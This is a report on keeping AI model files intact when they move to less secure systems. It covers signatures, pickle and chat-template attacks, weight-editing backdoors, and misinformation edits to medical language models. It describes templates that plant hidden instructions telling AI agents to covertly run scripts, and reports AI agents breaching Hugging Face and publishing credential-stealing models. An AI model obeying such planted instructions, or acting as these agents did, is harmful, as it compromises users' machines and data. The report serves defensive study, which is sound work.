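# Integrity of AI models when transferred to less secure computing environments

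## What is moved when a trained model is moved, and what does its integrity mean?

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. An organisation typically builds and tests those files in one place, such as a research cluster with few users and close monitoring, and then runs them somewhere else, perhaps on a hospital server, in a rented cloud account or on a laptop. Someone can alter, replace or copy the files during the transfer or at any time while they are at the destination. Work on the integrity of transferred models deals mainly with alteration and replacement, and with how to prevent or detect them.

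Ordinary software faces the same threat, and most of the defences come from software security. Models are harder to inspect, however. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, likens a model to a program whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading it, because so much depends on the weights, the numbers learned in training. An engineer can examine the code of a suspicious program, but testers observe a model's behaviour on only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a tampered copy can easily pass for the original unless someone compares the files.

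Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the files are unchanged, whether the running model is the approved one, and whether the approved model was sound to begin with. A hospital can hold an intact copy of the approved files while its server runs last year's version. It can also run the approved version of a model that somebody sabotaged during training.

### An invented example

Suppose a research team trains a model to find lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers, in CT scans. The team works in a trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and outputs leave only after a check. Once the trained weights pass that check, a medical device manufacturer turns them into a product by adding preprocessing settings and loading code and converting the weights to another file format. It uploads the result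 to a registry, an online store for models. A hospital downloads the files and runs them on a server next to its image archive. For each new scan, the software draws boxes around suspected nodules and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The radiologist's screen shows the boxes that score above a set threshold.

### The parts of a model package

A transfer along this route moves a *model package*: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer or image preprocessing, any templates, and any code that loads them. MONAI, an open-source project for AI in medical imaging, specifies that such packages must contain a licence, a weights file and a metadata file. They may also contain settings files, documentation and copies of the model in other formats. MONAI's own lung-nodule detector, *lung_nodule_ct_detection*, has separate folders for configuration, documentation, models and scripts.

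The weights determine how strongly each feature of the input affects the output. Changing them can alter any response, whether for every scan or only a few.

Preprocessing turns a raw scan into the array of numbers on which the weights operate. NVIDIA's *monai_lung_nodule_ct_detection*, a catalogue page for the same real detector, gives 0.703125 by 0.703125 by 1.25 millimetres as the voxel (three-dimensional pixel) size to which its developers resampled the scans. With a different voxel spacing, a nodule takes up a different number of voxels, so the weights are applied to shapes unlike those in training. EOLP's *VAUBAN*, the description page of a lung-nodule detector from 2026, lists a "strict dependence" on input normalisation and spacing among the model's limitations.

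The NVIDIA page also mentions a setting for the scans' coordinate convention. The two conventions have opposite left-right and front-back directions, so a wrong value can put a box on the wrong side of the chest. The right value depends on the hospital's own images, so a hospital may have a good reason to edit this file.

Other settings determine what the output means, and editing them doesn't change the weights. The example that accompanies MONAI's specification is a model that outlines the spleen. Its metadata file labels channel 0 "background" and channel 1 "spleen", and swapping those labels would reverse the meaning of the result for software that relies on them. In the invented lung-nodule package, raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would remove most boxes from the screen.

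An attacker can even replace the model by editing a configuration file. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a key in many configuration files, `_name_or_path`, that lets users fetch files from elsewhere. By changing this key, an attacker can redirect users to a malicious model in another repository, leaving the original weights file intact but unused.

Language models also need other parts, such as a tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces called tokens. If someone swaps two entries in the tokenizer's table, the model receives different words from those the user typed. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) examines a more elaborate case, in which a developer transplants the tokenizer of one model, the donor, into another. The donor passed its usual checks, but after the transplant, a token chosen by an attacker filled all 256 tokens of a reply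 to an ordinary prompt that the clean model answered fluently.

A chat template is a short program that arranges the instructions, the user's message and earlier replies into the single sequence that a language model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed the templates of eighteen models without changing any weights. They added fewer than ten lines, which put hidden instructions ahead of everything else only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. A check of the weights alone would therefore miss this kind of tampering.

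The loading code runs with the permissions of whoever starts the model, so a change to it can affect the machine as well as the model's answers. Documentation can matter too, because a false statement of intended use can lead staff to apply a sound model to the wrong patients.

Some of the software that determines a model's output is not transferred with it. MONAI's metadata file records the versions of the software libraries that the package expects, but the libraries are on the hospital's server. EOLP offers an optional precompiled version of its detector for one family of graphics processors and specific software versions. On any other machine, users run the ordinary model file and the software compiles a new version there, which takes several minutes. That compiled version then processes patients' scans, but it was not in the developer's package, so no list of the package's contents covers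 it.

### File formats

How these parts divide into files depends on the format. A PyTorch checkpoint, usually a .pt or .pth file, commonly relies on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. MONAI's required weights file is a PyTorch checkpoint of this kind.

A safetensors file contains a short description of the weights followed by the raw numbers, with no place for executable code. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models, created the format because of the risk in pickle, and it is now the hub's default (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

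ONNX is an open specification for the sequence of computations that makes up a model, together with its data types and operators. It lets a manufacturer train a model in one framework and run it in another.

GGUF is a binary format that packages a model in a single file, and it is widely used to run language models on local machines. According to its specification, GGML's *gguf.md*, the file contains all the information needed to load a model, including the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. Most GGUF files hold quantised models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. Fogel and colleagues put the number of GGUF files on Hugging Face at over 1.8 million in April 2026.

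The file format determines what a check of "the model file" covers. A GGUF file contains the template, so changing the template changes the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint. A hash of a safetensors file doesn't cover the tokenizer and settings, which are stored in separate files.

### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and confidentiality

A model package has *integrity* if nobody has changed it without authorisation since a stated point in time. Authorisation matters because some changes are legitimate, such as the hospital's correction to the coordinate setting, which breaks the match with the manufacturer's files. The point in time matters just as much. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes a claim about a model at the end of training from the same claim at publication, because an insider could have tampered with the model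 in between and it would still be unchanged since publication.

*Authenticity* means that a package comes from the party named as its source. *Provenance* is the record of who made a model, from what and by which steps: the training scans, the earlier model the team built on, the software and the conversions. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the package or learn what it contains.

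A package can have some of these and lack the rest:

- A stranger uploads a model under the manufacturer's name, and the hospital receives it exactly as the stranger made it. The package has kept its integrity since the upload and has no authenticity.
- The manufacturer delivers its genuine package, and nobody can say which pretrained model the research team started from. Integrity and authenticity are in order; provenance is missing, and if that earlier model contained a hidden behaviour, no one knows where to look.
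- A thief copies the package from the hospital's server and leaves the original alone. Confidentiality is gone and integrity is untouched. A developer who publishes weights for everyone has given up confidentiality on purpose and may still care a great deal about integrity.
- The hospital stores the package in encrypted form, and an intruder who cannot read it puts back an older encrypted copy with a known fault. The contents stay secret throughout, but the hospital is no longer running what it installed.

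None of the four ensures that a model is good. CoSAI likewise says that signing a model does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A *hash* is a short fixed-length value that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or 100 gigabytes of weights, and a change to any byte produces a different value. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), it must be difficult to find two inputs with the same hash (collision resistance) or an input that yields a given hash (preimage resistance). To pass a check against a recorded SHA-256 hash, an altered weights file would need to have exactly that hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make such a file. A *manifest* lists every file in a package with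 its hash, so the same protection covers the settings and the code.

Comparing hashes reliably detects tampering only if the hospital obtained the original hash from a source outside the attacker's control, such as a letter from the manufacturer. Suppose the registry offers the package *F* and its hash *H(F)* on the same page. The hospital can detect a damaged download by computing the hash of the file it received and comparing it with *H(F)*. But an attacker who controls the registry can replace *F* with an altered package *F′*, compute *H(F′)*, which requires no secret, and post it in place of *H(F)*. The hospital's comparison then succeeds. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because it delivers whatever the registry sends. Sharif also notes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects a model during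 download but not against modification after the connection ends.

With a *digital signature*, the parties don't need a letter for every release. The manufacturer generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one for an altered manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format in which one signature covers a model's weights, configuration and tokenizer.

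The attacker at the registry can still sign the altered package with their own key and post the matching public key. If the hospital takes its keys from the registry, it is no better off than with the hash. A *certificate* addresses this. It is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular organisation. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the hospital already has on its machines and trusts.

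Not every signer uses an outside authority. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists self-signed certificates and Sigstore as options. With a self-signed certificate, the signer vouches for itself, which many organisations' security policies discourage. Sigstore is a service that spares the signer from looking after a long-lived key. Whichever method the parties choose, the check depends on someone having correctly tied a key to a name. Gan and Ghodsi assume that this infrastructure is secure. An attacker who steals the private key or obtains a false certificate defeats the check without having to break the cryptography.

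### Less secure environments and the attacker's positions

One environment can be less secure than another in several ordinary ways. The TRE in the invented example admits a short list of researchers. On the hospital's server, the radiology IT staff, the database administrators and the supplier of the image archive may all hold accounts that can change files. If the supplier does its maintenance over a remote connection, a password stolen from the supplier also gives access to the hospital's server. Security updates may arrive late because staff cannot easily take a clinical system offline, and a known flaw then gives outsiders an administrator's rights. If the hospital rents shared hardware, whoever runs the underlying machine can ordinarily read and alter what its customers run on it. A person with physical access can start the server from another disk and bypass its file permissions. If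 nobody monitors changes, an edit to the model can stay in clinical use for months.

An attacker along the lung-nodule route could occupy any of five positions.

| Position | Place in the invented example | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Research team or manufacturer | Alter the model before anyone computes a hash or signs |
| Converter | Whoever changes the file format or quantises the weights | Add a change during a step that rewrites the files anyway |
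| Repository | The registry, or an intruder who controls it | Replace the package and any hash beside it |
| Network | Between manufacturer and registry, or registry and hospital | Swap files in transit if the connection is not secure |
| Host administrator | The hospital's server | Alter files after the hospital has checked them |

An insider can compromise a model even in a protected environment. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. A signature that the manufacturer added after such sabotage would certify the sabotaged version. After the transfer, the host administrator can exploit any delay between checking a file and loading it, so CoSAI advises verifying the model immediately before it is loaded from disk into memory, as well as after download.

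The converter is the hardest of the five to check with hashes. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a quantised model as a new artefact that needs its own provenance record. This makes sense because an honest conversion changes the weights file just as a malicious one does, so neither result matches the original hash. Anyone can act as the converter for an open language model. Fogel and colleagues report that the original developers usually release full-precision weights and that volunteers produce most of the quantised files people run. The attacker they describe needs no access to training or to the victim's machine, only an account from which to publish a modified copy.

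## How can a model be altered or replaced on its way?

An attacker somewhere between publisher and user can target either the computer that loads the model or the model's answers. In the first kind of attack, the attacker gets their own program to run on the computer and uses it to steal passwords or files, while the model may go on working normally. In the second, the attacker makes the model's answers wrong or misleading without compromising the computer. In the lung-nodule example, the first kind could give an outsider the hospital's passwords, and the second could hide nodules from the radiologist. The two kinds need different defences, because running the model in an isolated process without network access limits the harm to the computer but does not protect the answers.

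### Impersonation and reused names

An attacker can publish a model under a legitimate-looking name without access to anyone's systems. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that then appeared on Hugging Face with a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's description. Its instructions were to start the model by running a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

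According to The Hacker News (2026), the imitation topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as calling these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of real victims is unknown. The inflated count was probably part of the deception, since many users take a high download count as a sign that a model is safe. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, all under one account name.

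The script looked up the address of its next stage on a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch to different malware without editing the repository. A hospital that hashed the repository's files on Monday and Friday would have found no change, even if the script had started installing different malware in between.

An account name can also pass to a new owner. Suppose the manufacturer of the lung-nodule detector closes its account, and the registry lets a newcomer register the same name. Any hospital script that downloads the latest version from that name would then fetch whatever the newcomer has uploaded. The hospital can prevent this by pinning the download to a commit identifier, which specifies one saved state of the repository, because altered files would have a different identifier. Account names on Hugging Face can also change. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging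 Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account that published one malicious model, changed its name and published another about five hours later.

### A compromised account or hub

Checking the publisher's name doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account and uploads an altered model to a repository that people already trust, with its badges and download counts still in place. The paper also describes an attacker who changes the copy in a cache of earlier downloads, so later loads use the altered copy even though the original repository is clean.

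An intruder inside the hub's own systems could do this to many publishers at once. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* identifies them as OpenAI's models. The agents first used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. One was in a loader that ran code from the dataset, and the other was in a template in a configuration file. From the first machine they compromised, the agents collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

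On 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on its platform), and said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company later found no unauthorised commit or package in its software supply chain, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach adds that this finding doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

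Both statements are based on the company's own investigation, with help from outside specialists. A publisher who had kept hashes of its models somewhere else could check the claim for those models by downloading the files and comparing their hashes with the saved ones.

### Code that runs when a model loads

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, such as a model, and one of those instructions can call a function on the user's machine. The model may still load and work as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that they opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's computer. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* says that an unusual compression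 format got them past Hugging Face's pickle scanner.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded only weights and other plain data from a checkpoint, which blocks the usual pickle attack. Users who run an older version or turn this setting off are still exposed, including hospitals that load MONAI's checkpoints with outdated software.

Some models also come with Python files that the loading software has to run. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a settings file can describe a standard network but not a new kind of layer, so the developer must supply code for it. Hugging Face's *transformers* library runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. The code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. The paper's example of a model with such code is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model, so turning the option on is not a sign of carelessness.

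To measure how common this is, Siddiq and colleagues collected the file lists of all repositories on five platforms. On four platforms, they counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained a Python file with one of the names that loaders look for. They counted every repository on the fifth, OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code | Share | Documented malware check on uploads, October 2025 |
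|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automated scanning |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | Review by maintainers |

The shares on the large platforms are small, but the total is about 46,000 repositories. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code from the rest of the machine when a model loads.

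The researchers then traced which of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading. They searched the resulting 67,009 files for weaknesses and malware with four tools. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings there concerned the `assert` statement, which is common and mostly harmless. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, mainly for unsafe ways of reading saved objects, which is more serious. These results describe careless code that an attacker might exploit, and the study doesn't confirm that any of the repositories was malicious.

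Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions among developers about the option. Many users thought it only allowed metadata to be loaded. These users would have no reason to read a model's Python files before agreeing to run them.

An attack in November 2026 combined several of these methods. JFrog, a software security company, traced it to an AI agent called ARTEX, and ThreatRoundup summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November the agent published a supposed language model whose configuration directed the loader to malicious Python files. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the software that processes templates. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. On a company's network, this would look like ordinary traffic to a site its engineers use every day.

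Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and thereby published its API key and database password, which let JFrog identify it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from any real victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. The damage was negligible, but the case suggests that an attacker can now delegate to an AI agent most of the work of building, publishing and testing a malicious model.

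### A gap between the check and the load

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off expects no code from the repository to run. In 2026 researchers at the security company Zafran found three flaws that defeated this protection in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, according to The Hacker News.

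The library fetched a model in two requests. It first fetched the configuration file and checked it for custom code. It then fetched the rest of the repository and loaded it without checking again. This left a check-to-use gap, an interval between verifying a file and loading it in which someone can change it. An attacker who edited the repository between the two requests could get code past the check.

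In Zafran's tests, the interval was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download, when the user had no saved copy. An attacker would therefore find it very hard to target a particular victim. However, according to Zafran, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the owner of a popular repository could briefly add the malicious setting and then remove it, catching some users by chance. Anyone who inspected the repository afterwards would see a clean current version.

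The other two flaws didn't depend on timing. In one, the loader would run a file with a particular name that the check did not look for. The other covered several related cases, including one in which the library skipped the check for a model already on the user's disk.

Hugging Face fixed all three in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran says it also found a similar flaw in *transformers*, which Hugging Face has acknowledged.

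### Chat templates and data after the weights

A chat template runs before every reply, so a poisoned one can change a model's answers for as long as the user keeps the file. Fogel and colleagues showed this in experiments with test models. Pillar Security (2025), which had published the method that July, also pointed out that an attacker can make the hub's web page display a clean template while the file that users download contains a poisoned one. Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. By its account, the platforms did not consider it a vulnerability in their own products and left users to vet models. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found that nearly all of the GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a template.

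In November 2026, Düzgün reported real attacks of this kind in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on the site Malspark. The article describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title overstates this result, because the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and most downloads may not have led to an infection. Düzgün acknowledges the first point in the text.

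The account Mir2k published two of the models, which were downloaded 1,946 times. Each contained a Windows program after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the program did not affect loading or the model's answers. The template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The program could record keystrokes, steal saved passwords and take pictures with the webcam.

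The attacker uploaded both models with clean templates, on 22 and 24 November, and replaced the templates on the 26th. A review of the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, although the hidden program was already in the files. The same account had also created twelve empty repositories with the names of models that people expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), presumably to be first in the search results when those models came out.

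The account timdedid published the other three. When the user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction. The instruction was meant for AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, and it told the agent to download a script and run it out of sight. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

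Both accounts used the model's answers to get into the computer. None of the five templates was mainly meant to produce wrong answers, unlike those of Fogel and colleagues. A template meant to do that might be much harder to find. It needs only a few ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to understate the risks of a certain drug, and no command or web address that a scanner could search for.

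Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked parts of Düzgün's report. A model on Ollama, another platform for local models, had the same SHA-256 hash that Düzgün had published for one of the malicious files. It was still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. By that day Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. These findings confirm that the files existed and suggest that Hugging Face took the report seriously, but the malware analysis and the scan totals still rest on Düzgün's report alone. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for a Hong Kong news site, later gave a count of 2,807 downloads before the removal.

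Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This low rate is only partly reassuring because the scan covered a single day, and Hugging Face had already removed the repositories that JFrog reported two days earlier. Düzgün's detection tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so the count is of little use for judging other kinds of attack.

ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed template when the model starts, so that the one in the downloaded file is not used. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and with the same weights, but the rebuilt file no longer matches the publisher's hash.

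### What safetensors and scanners stop

The safetensors format stops two of these attacks. Its weights file has no place for code, so the pickle attack fails. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects a file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, so appending data after the weights fails too. But the format covers only the weights file. A repository can hold its weights in safetensors and still include malicious Python code, a poisoned template or a setup script like the one in the imitation of Privacy Filter.

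The program that reads a data-only file can also have flaws. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post that an AI agent wrote for Suiche's site, describes how a flaw in Ollama's processing of GGUF files let an outsider read parts of the program's memory.

Scanners look for known signs of malware. According to Siddiq and colleagues, Hugging Face runs several on every upload, including an antivirus program, a pickle scanner and products from outside companies. They catch crude attacks and copies of old ones. The cases from 2026 suggest several ways past them:

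- **File size.** Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, says that it scans only files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion weights at four bits each takes up about 4.5 GB.
- **Disguise.** In one of the Mir2k models the hidden program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises. ThreatRoundup reports that neither the antivirus nor the pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files.
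- **Code outside the weights file.** The second model in the JFrog case had no weights at all, only code and settings, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. When Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses on their collection, the scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly examine saved model files.
- **Malware stored elsewhere.** The Privacy Filter script downloaded its malware later, so the malicious program itself was never in the repository for a scanner to find.

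False alarms are also a problem. Siddiq and colleagues searched the loading code with more than 7,600 malware rules. On Hugging Face, 82.5% of the matches came from a single rule for a 3D graphics file format. A hospital's security team that received such a list would have to work through thousands of harmless matches and might well stop before reaching a real one.

Neither defence helps if the attacker changes only the weights, because the result is still a valid safetensors file, with no code in it and no known pattern for a scanner to match.

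## What can an attacker achieve by changing only the weights?

An attacker who changes only the weights can make a model less accurate overall, make it give a chosen false answer, or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An inspector can detect any such change by comparing the file with the original or checking it against the original's hash. Without the original or its hash, the inspector has to study the weights or test the model, and both can miss a careful edit.

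### Why weights are hard to inspect

To make an ordinary program overlook one patient's nodules, an attacker has to write a condition into the code, such as "if the name is X, report nothing", and a reviewer can find that line. A neural network has no such lines. Each result depends on a huge number of multiplications and additions, a single weight usually affects many different answers, and the weights are not labeled by purpose.

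Weights can encode a hidden condition, as in this invented example. A small network reads white handwritten digits on a black background, where black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels 1. One unit adds up the nine pixels in the lower-right corner, subtracts 8.5, and passes on the result if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Digits rarely reach the corner, so the unit normally passes on 0 and has no effect. If someone paints the corner white, the sum is 9 and the unit passes on 0.5. A weight of 100 in the next layer then adds 50 to the score for the answer "0", which outweighs everything else in the image.

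The unit works like an if-statement, but the file stores it as only eleven numbers among perhaps hundreds of thousands. An attacker could also spread the effect over several units so that no single number stands out. Ordinary test images never activate the unit, so the network's measured accuracy stays the same.

### Degradation, false answers and backdoors

General degradation is the easiest of the three aims. An attacker can add random noise to the weights, and faults in a computer's memory can do similar damage by accident. Any reasonable test would reveal a large loss of accuracy, but radiologists might attribute a small loss to a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

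To produce a targeted false answer, the attacker changes how the model handles one subject without changing how it handles others. The lung-nodule detector might stop marking nodules that touch the chest wall, or a language model might give the wrong maximum dose for one drug. The error appears every time the subject comes up, so testers will find it if they happen to include that subject.

A backdoor is harder to find by testing because testers don't know which trigger the attacker chose. In the lung-nodule example, the trigger could be a small bright square in the corner of a scan. However, the attacker then needs some access to the hospital's images to add the square to a patient's scan, whereas a targeted false answer can harm patients without any further action by the attacker.

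### A false answer in a medical language model

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can insert false medical statements into a language model by changing about 1.1% of its weights. One example was the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it treats high blood sugar. The researchers tested four open models with six to eight billion weights each: GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Meditron, a version of Llama 2 further trained on medical text. They used GPT-4o to help produce a test set of 1,025 false statements. A doctor checked 50 of the entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

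The attack relies on earlier research suggesting that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table. The first half of such a layer turns text about a subject, such as insulin, into a list of numbers *k*, the key. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights *W*. The result is another list, the value *v* = *Wk*, which steers the model towards what it has learned about insulin. The attack has three steps:

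1. Run text about insulin through the model and record the key *k*.
2. Search for a value *v*′ that makes the model complete the sentence with "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar).
3. Replace *W* with a matrix *W*′ that turns *k* into *v*′.

A formula gives the new matrix directly:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the keys, which records how their entries vary together. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v*′ − *Wk*) = *v*′, so the layer now returns the false value for insulin. For the key *q* of another subject, the layer's result changes by (*v*′ − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*q* / *u*ᵀ*k*. This factor is close to zero if *q* has little in common with *k*, so answers about other subjects hardly change. The edit is precise because of its form, not because it is small, since 1.1% of a model with six billion weights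 is still about 66 million numbers.

An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed results for GPT-J on a slightly different set of 1,038 statements. It counts an attack as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the false completion than to the true one.

| Measure (GPT-J, 2023 version) | Before the edit | After the edit |
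|---|---|---|
| False completion more probable | 2.41% | 99.7% |
| The same, with the prompt rephrased | 3.89% | 95.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so an unchanged value means its general command of language is intact. The 2024 article also reports a high success rate and unchanged perplexity. But it measures success by how many words or word pieces match the false statement, so the two versions' success rates are not comparable.

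Unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that the model's other medical answers are still correct, because perplexity is an average over many words and a few dozen wrong facts about drugs might barely change it.

The researchers also tried the attack on questions from the US medical licensing exam, using 1,048 false statements related to the questions. The edited Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time, though a different answer is not always a wrong one. Getting a model to complete a false statement evidently doesn't always change its answers to harder questions on the same subject.

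Han and colleagues conclude that the models absorb the false facts, because the errors also appear in rephrased prompts and longer texts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested models edited with ROME, the editing method behind the formula above, by putting extra text before the question, such as the original answer repeated several times. Some edited models went back to the original answer, so the edit had not erased the old fact. But a doctor who asks an ordinary question, without such extra text, could still get the false answer.

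The same kind of edit can also weaken a model's safety training. In the 2024 study, it raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful content out of Llama 3 from 2% to 58%.

All four models date from 2021 to 2024, and the researchers caution that larger models may respond differently. An independent study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), included the larger commercial model GPT-4o. It used fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) instead of a direct edit. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on false answers about drugs, its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell only from 80.83% to 80.20%. Its score on PubMedQA, which is based on research abstracts, fell from 67.70% to 61.20%. A hospital that tested the model only on the exam questions would probably not have noticed the change.

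### Planting a backdoor by editing weights

Researchers have planted backdoors with the same family of editing methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, describes one attack that needed only 15 ordinary examples and their altered counterparts. Its success rate was often near 100% on models of up to six billion weights. In another attack, the trigger was a topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed word, so testers can't find it by trying rare words.

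An attacker may no longer need to know these methods. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose language models the weights of a small target model and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The language models had no data for the task. They were also not allowed to run the target model or to compute gradients, the usual guide for adjusting weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets:

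| Target model | Trigger | Weights changed | Accuracy without trigger, before and after | Success with trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | White 3×3 patch in the corner | 6 (under 0.01%) | 94.99%, 94.99% | 0.58%, 100% |
| Photo classifier (ResNet-18) | White 4×4 patch in the corner | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96%, 90.53% | 1.29%, 100% |
| News classifier (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights) | The word "flag" after the article | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79%, 94.50% | 0.94%, 100% |

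Success here means that the model assigned a triggered input to the attacker's chosen class, for example by labelling a photo of a dog as an aeroplane. The small success rates before the edit come from the original models' ordinary mistakes.

The other four language models all succeeded with the digit classifier and three with the photo classifier, but none with the news classifier. Some of their edits did obvious damage. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted a working backdoor in the photo classifier but reduced its accuracy to 69.47%, which any test would reveal. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of repeated attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how reliably a language model can make them. The classifiers were also tiny by current standards.

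*Explainability Matters* (2021) comes closer to the lung-nodule example. Its experiments used DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to recognise 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The triggers ranged from a single pixel to a 4×4-pixel square. These backdoors came from altered training images, not from edits to a finished model.

The photo classifier gives some idea of what an attacker can achieve by directly editing an image model. The attack succeeded on every photo with the 4×4 patch, and accuracy on photos without it fell by 1.43 percentage points. A hospital with a few hundred test scans could easily miss a loss of that size. But the photos measured only 32×32 pixels, so the patch covered about 1.6% of each image. The same patch would cover far less of an X-ray, so the result may not hold for X-rays.

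### Backdoors that feasible tests cannot find

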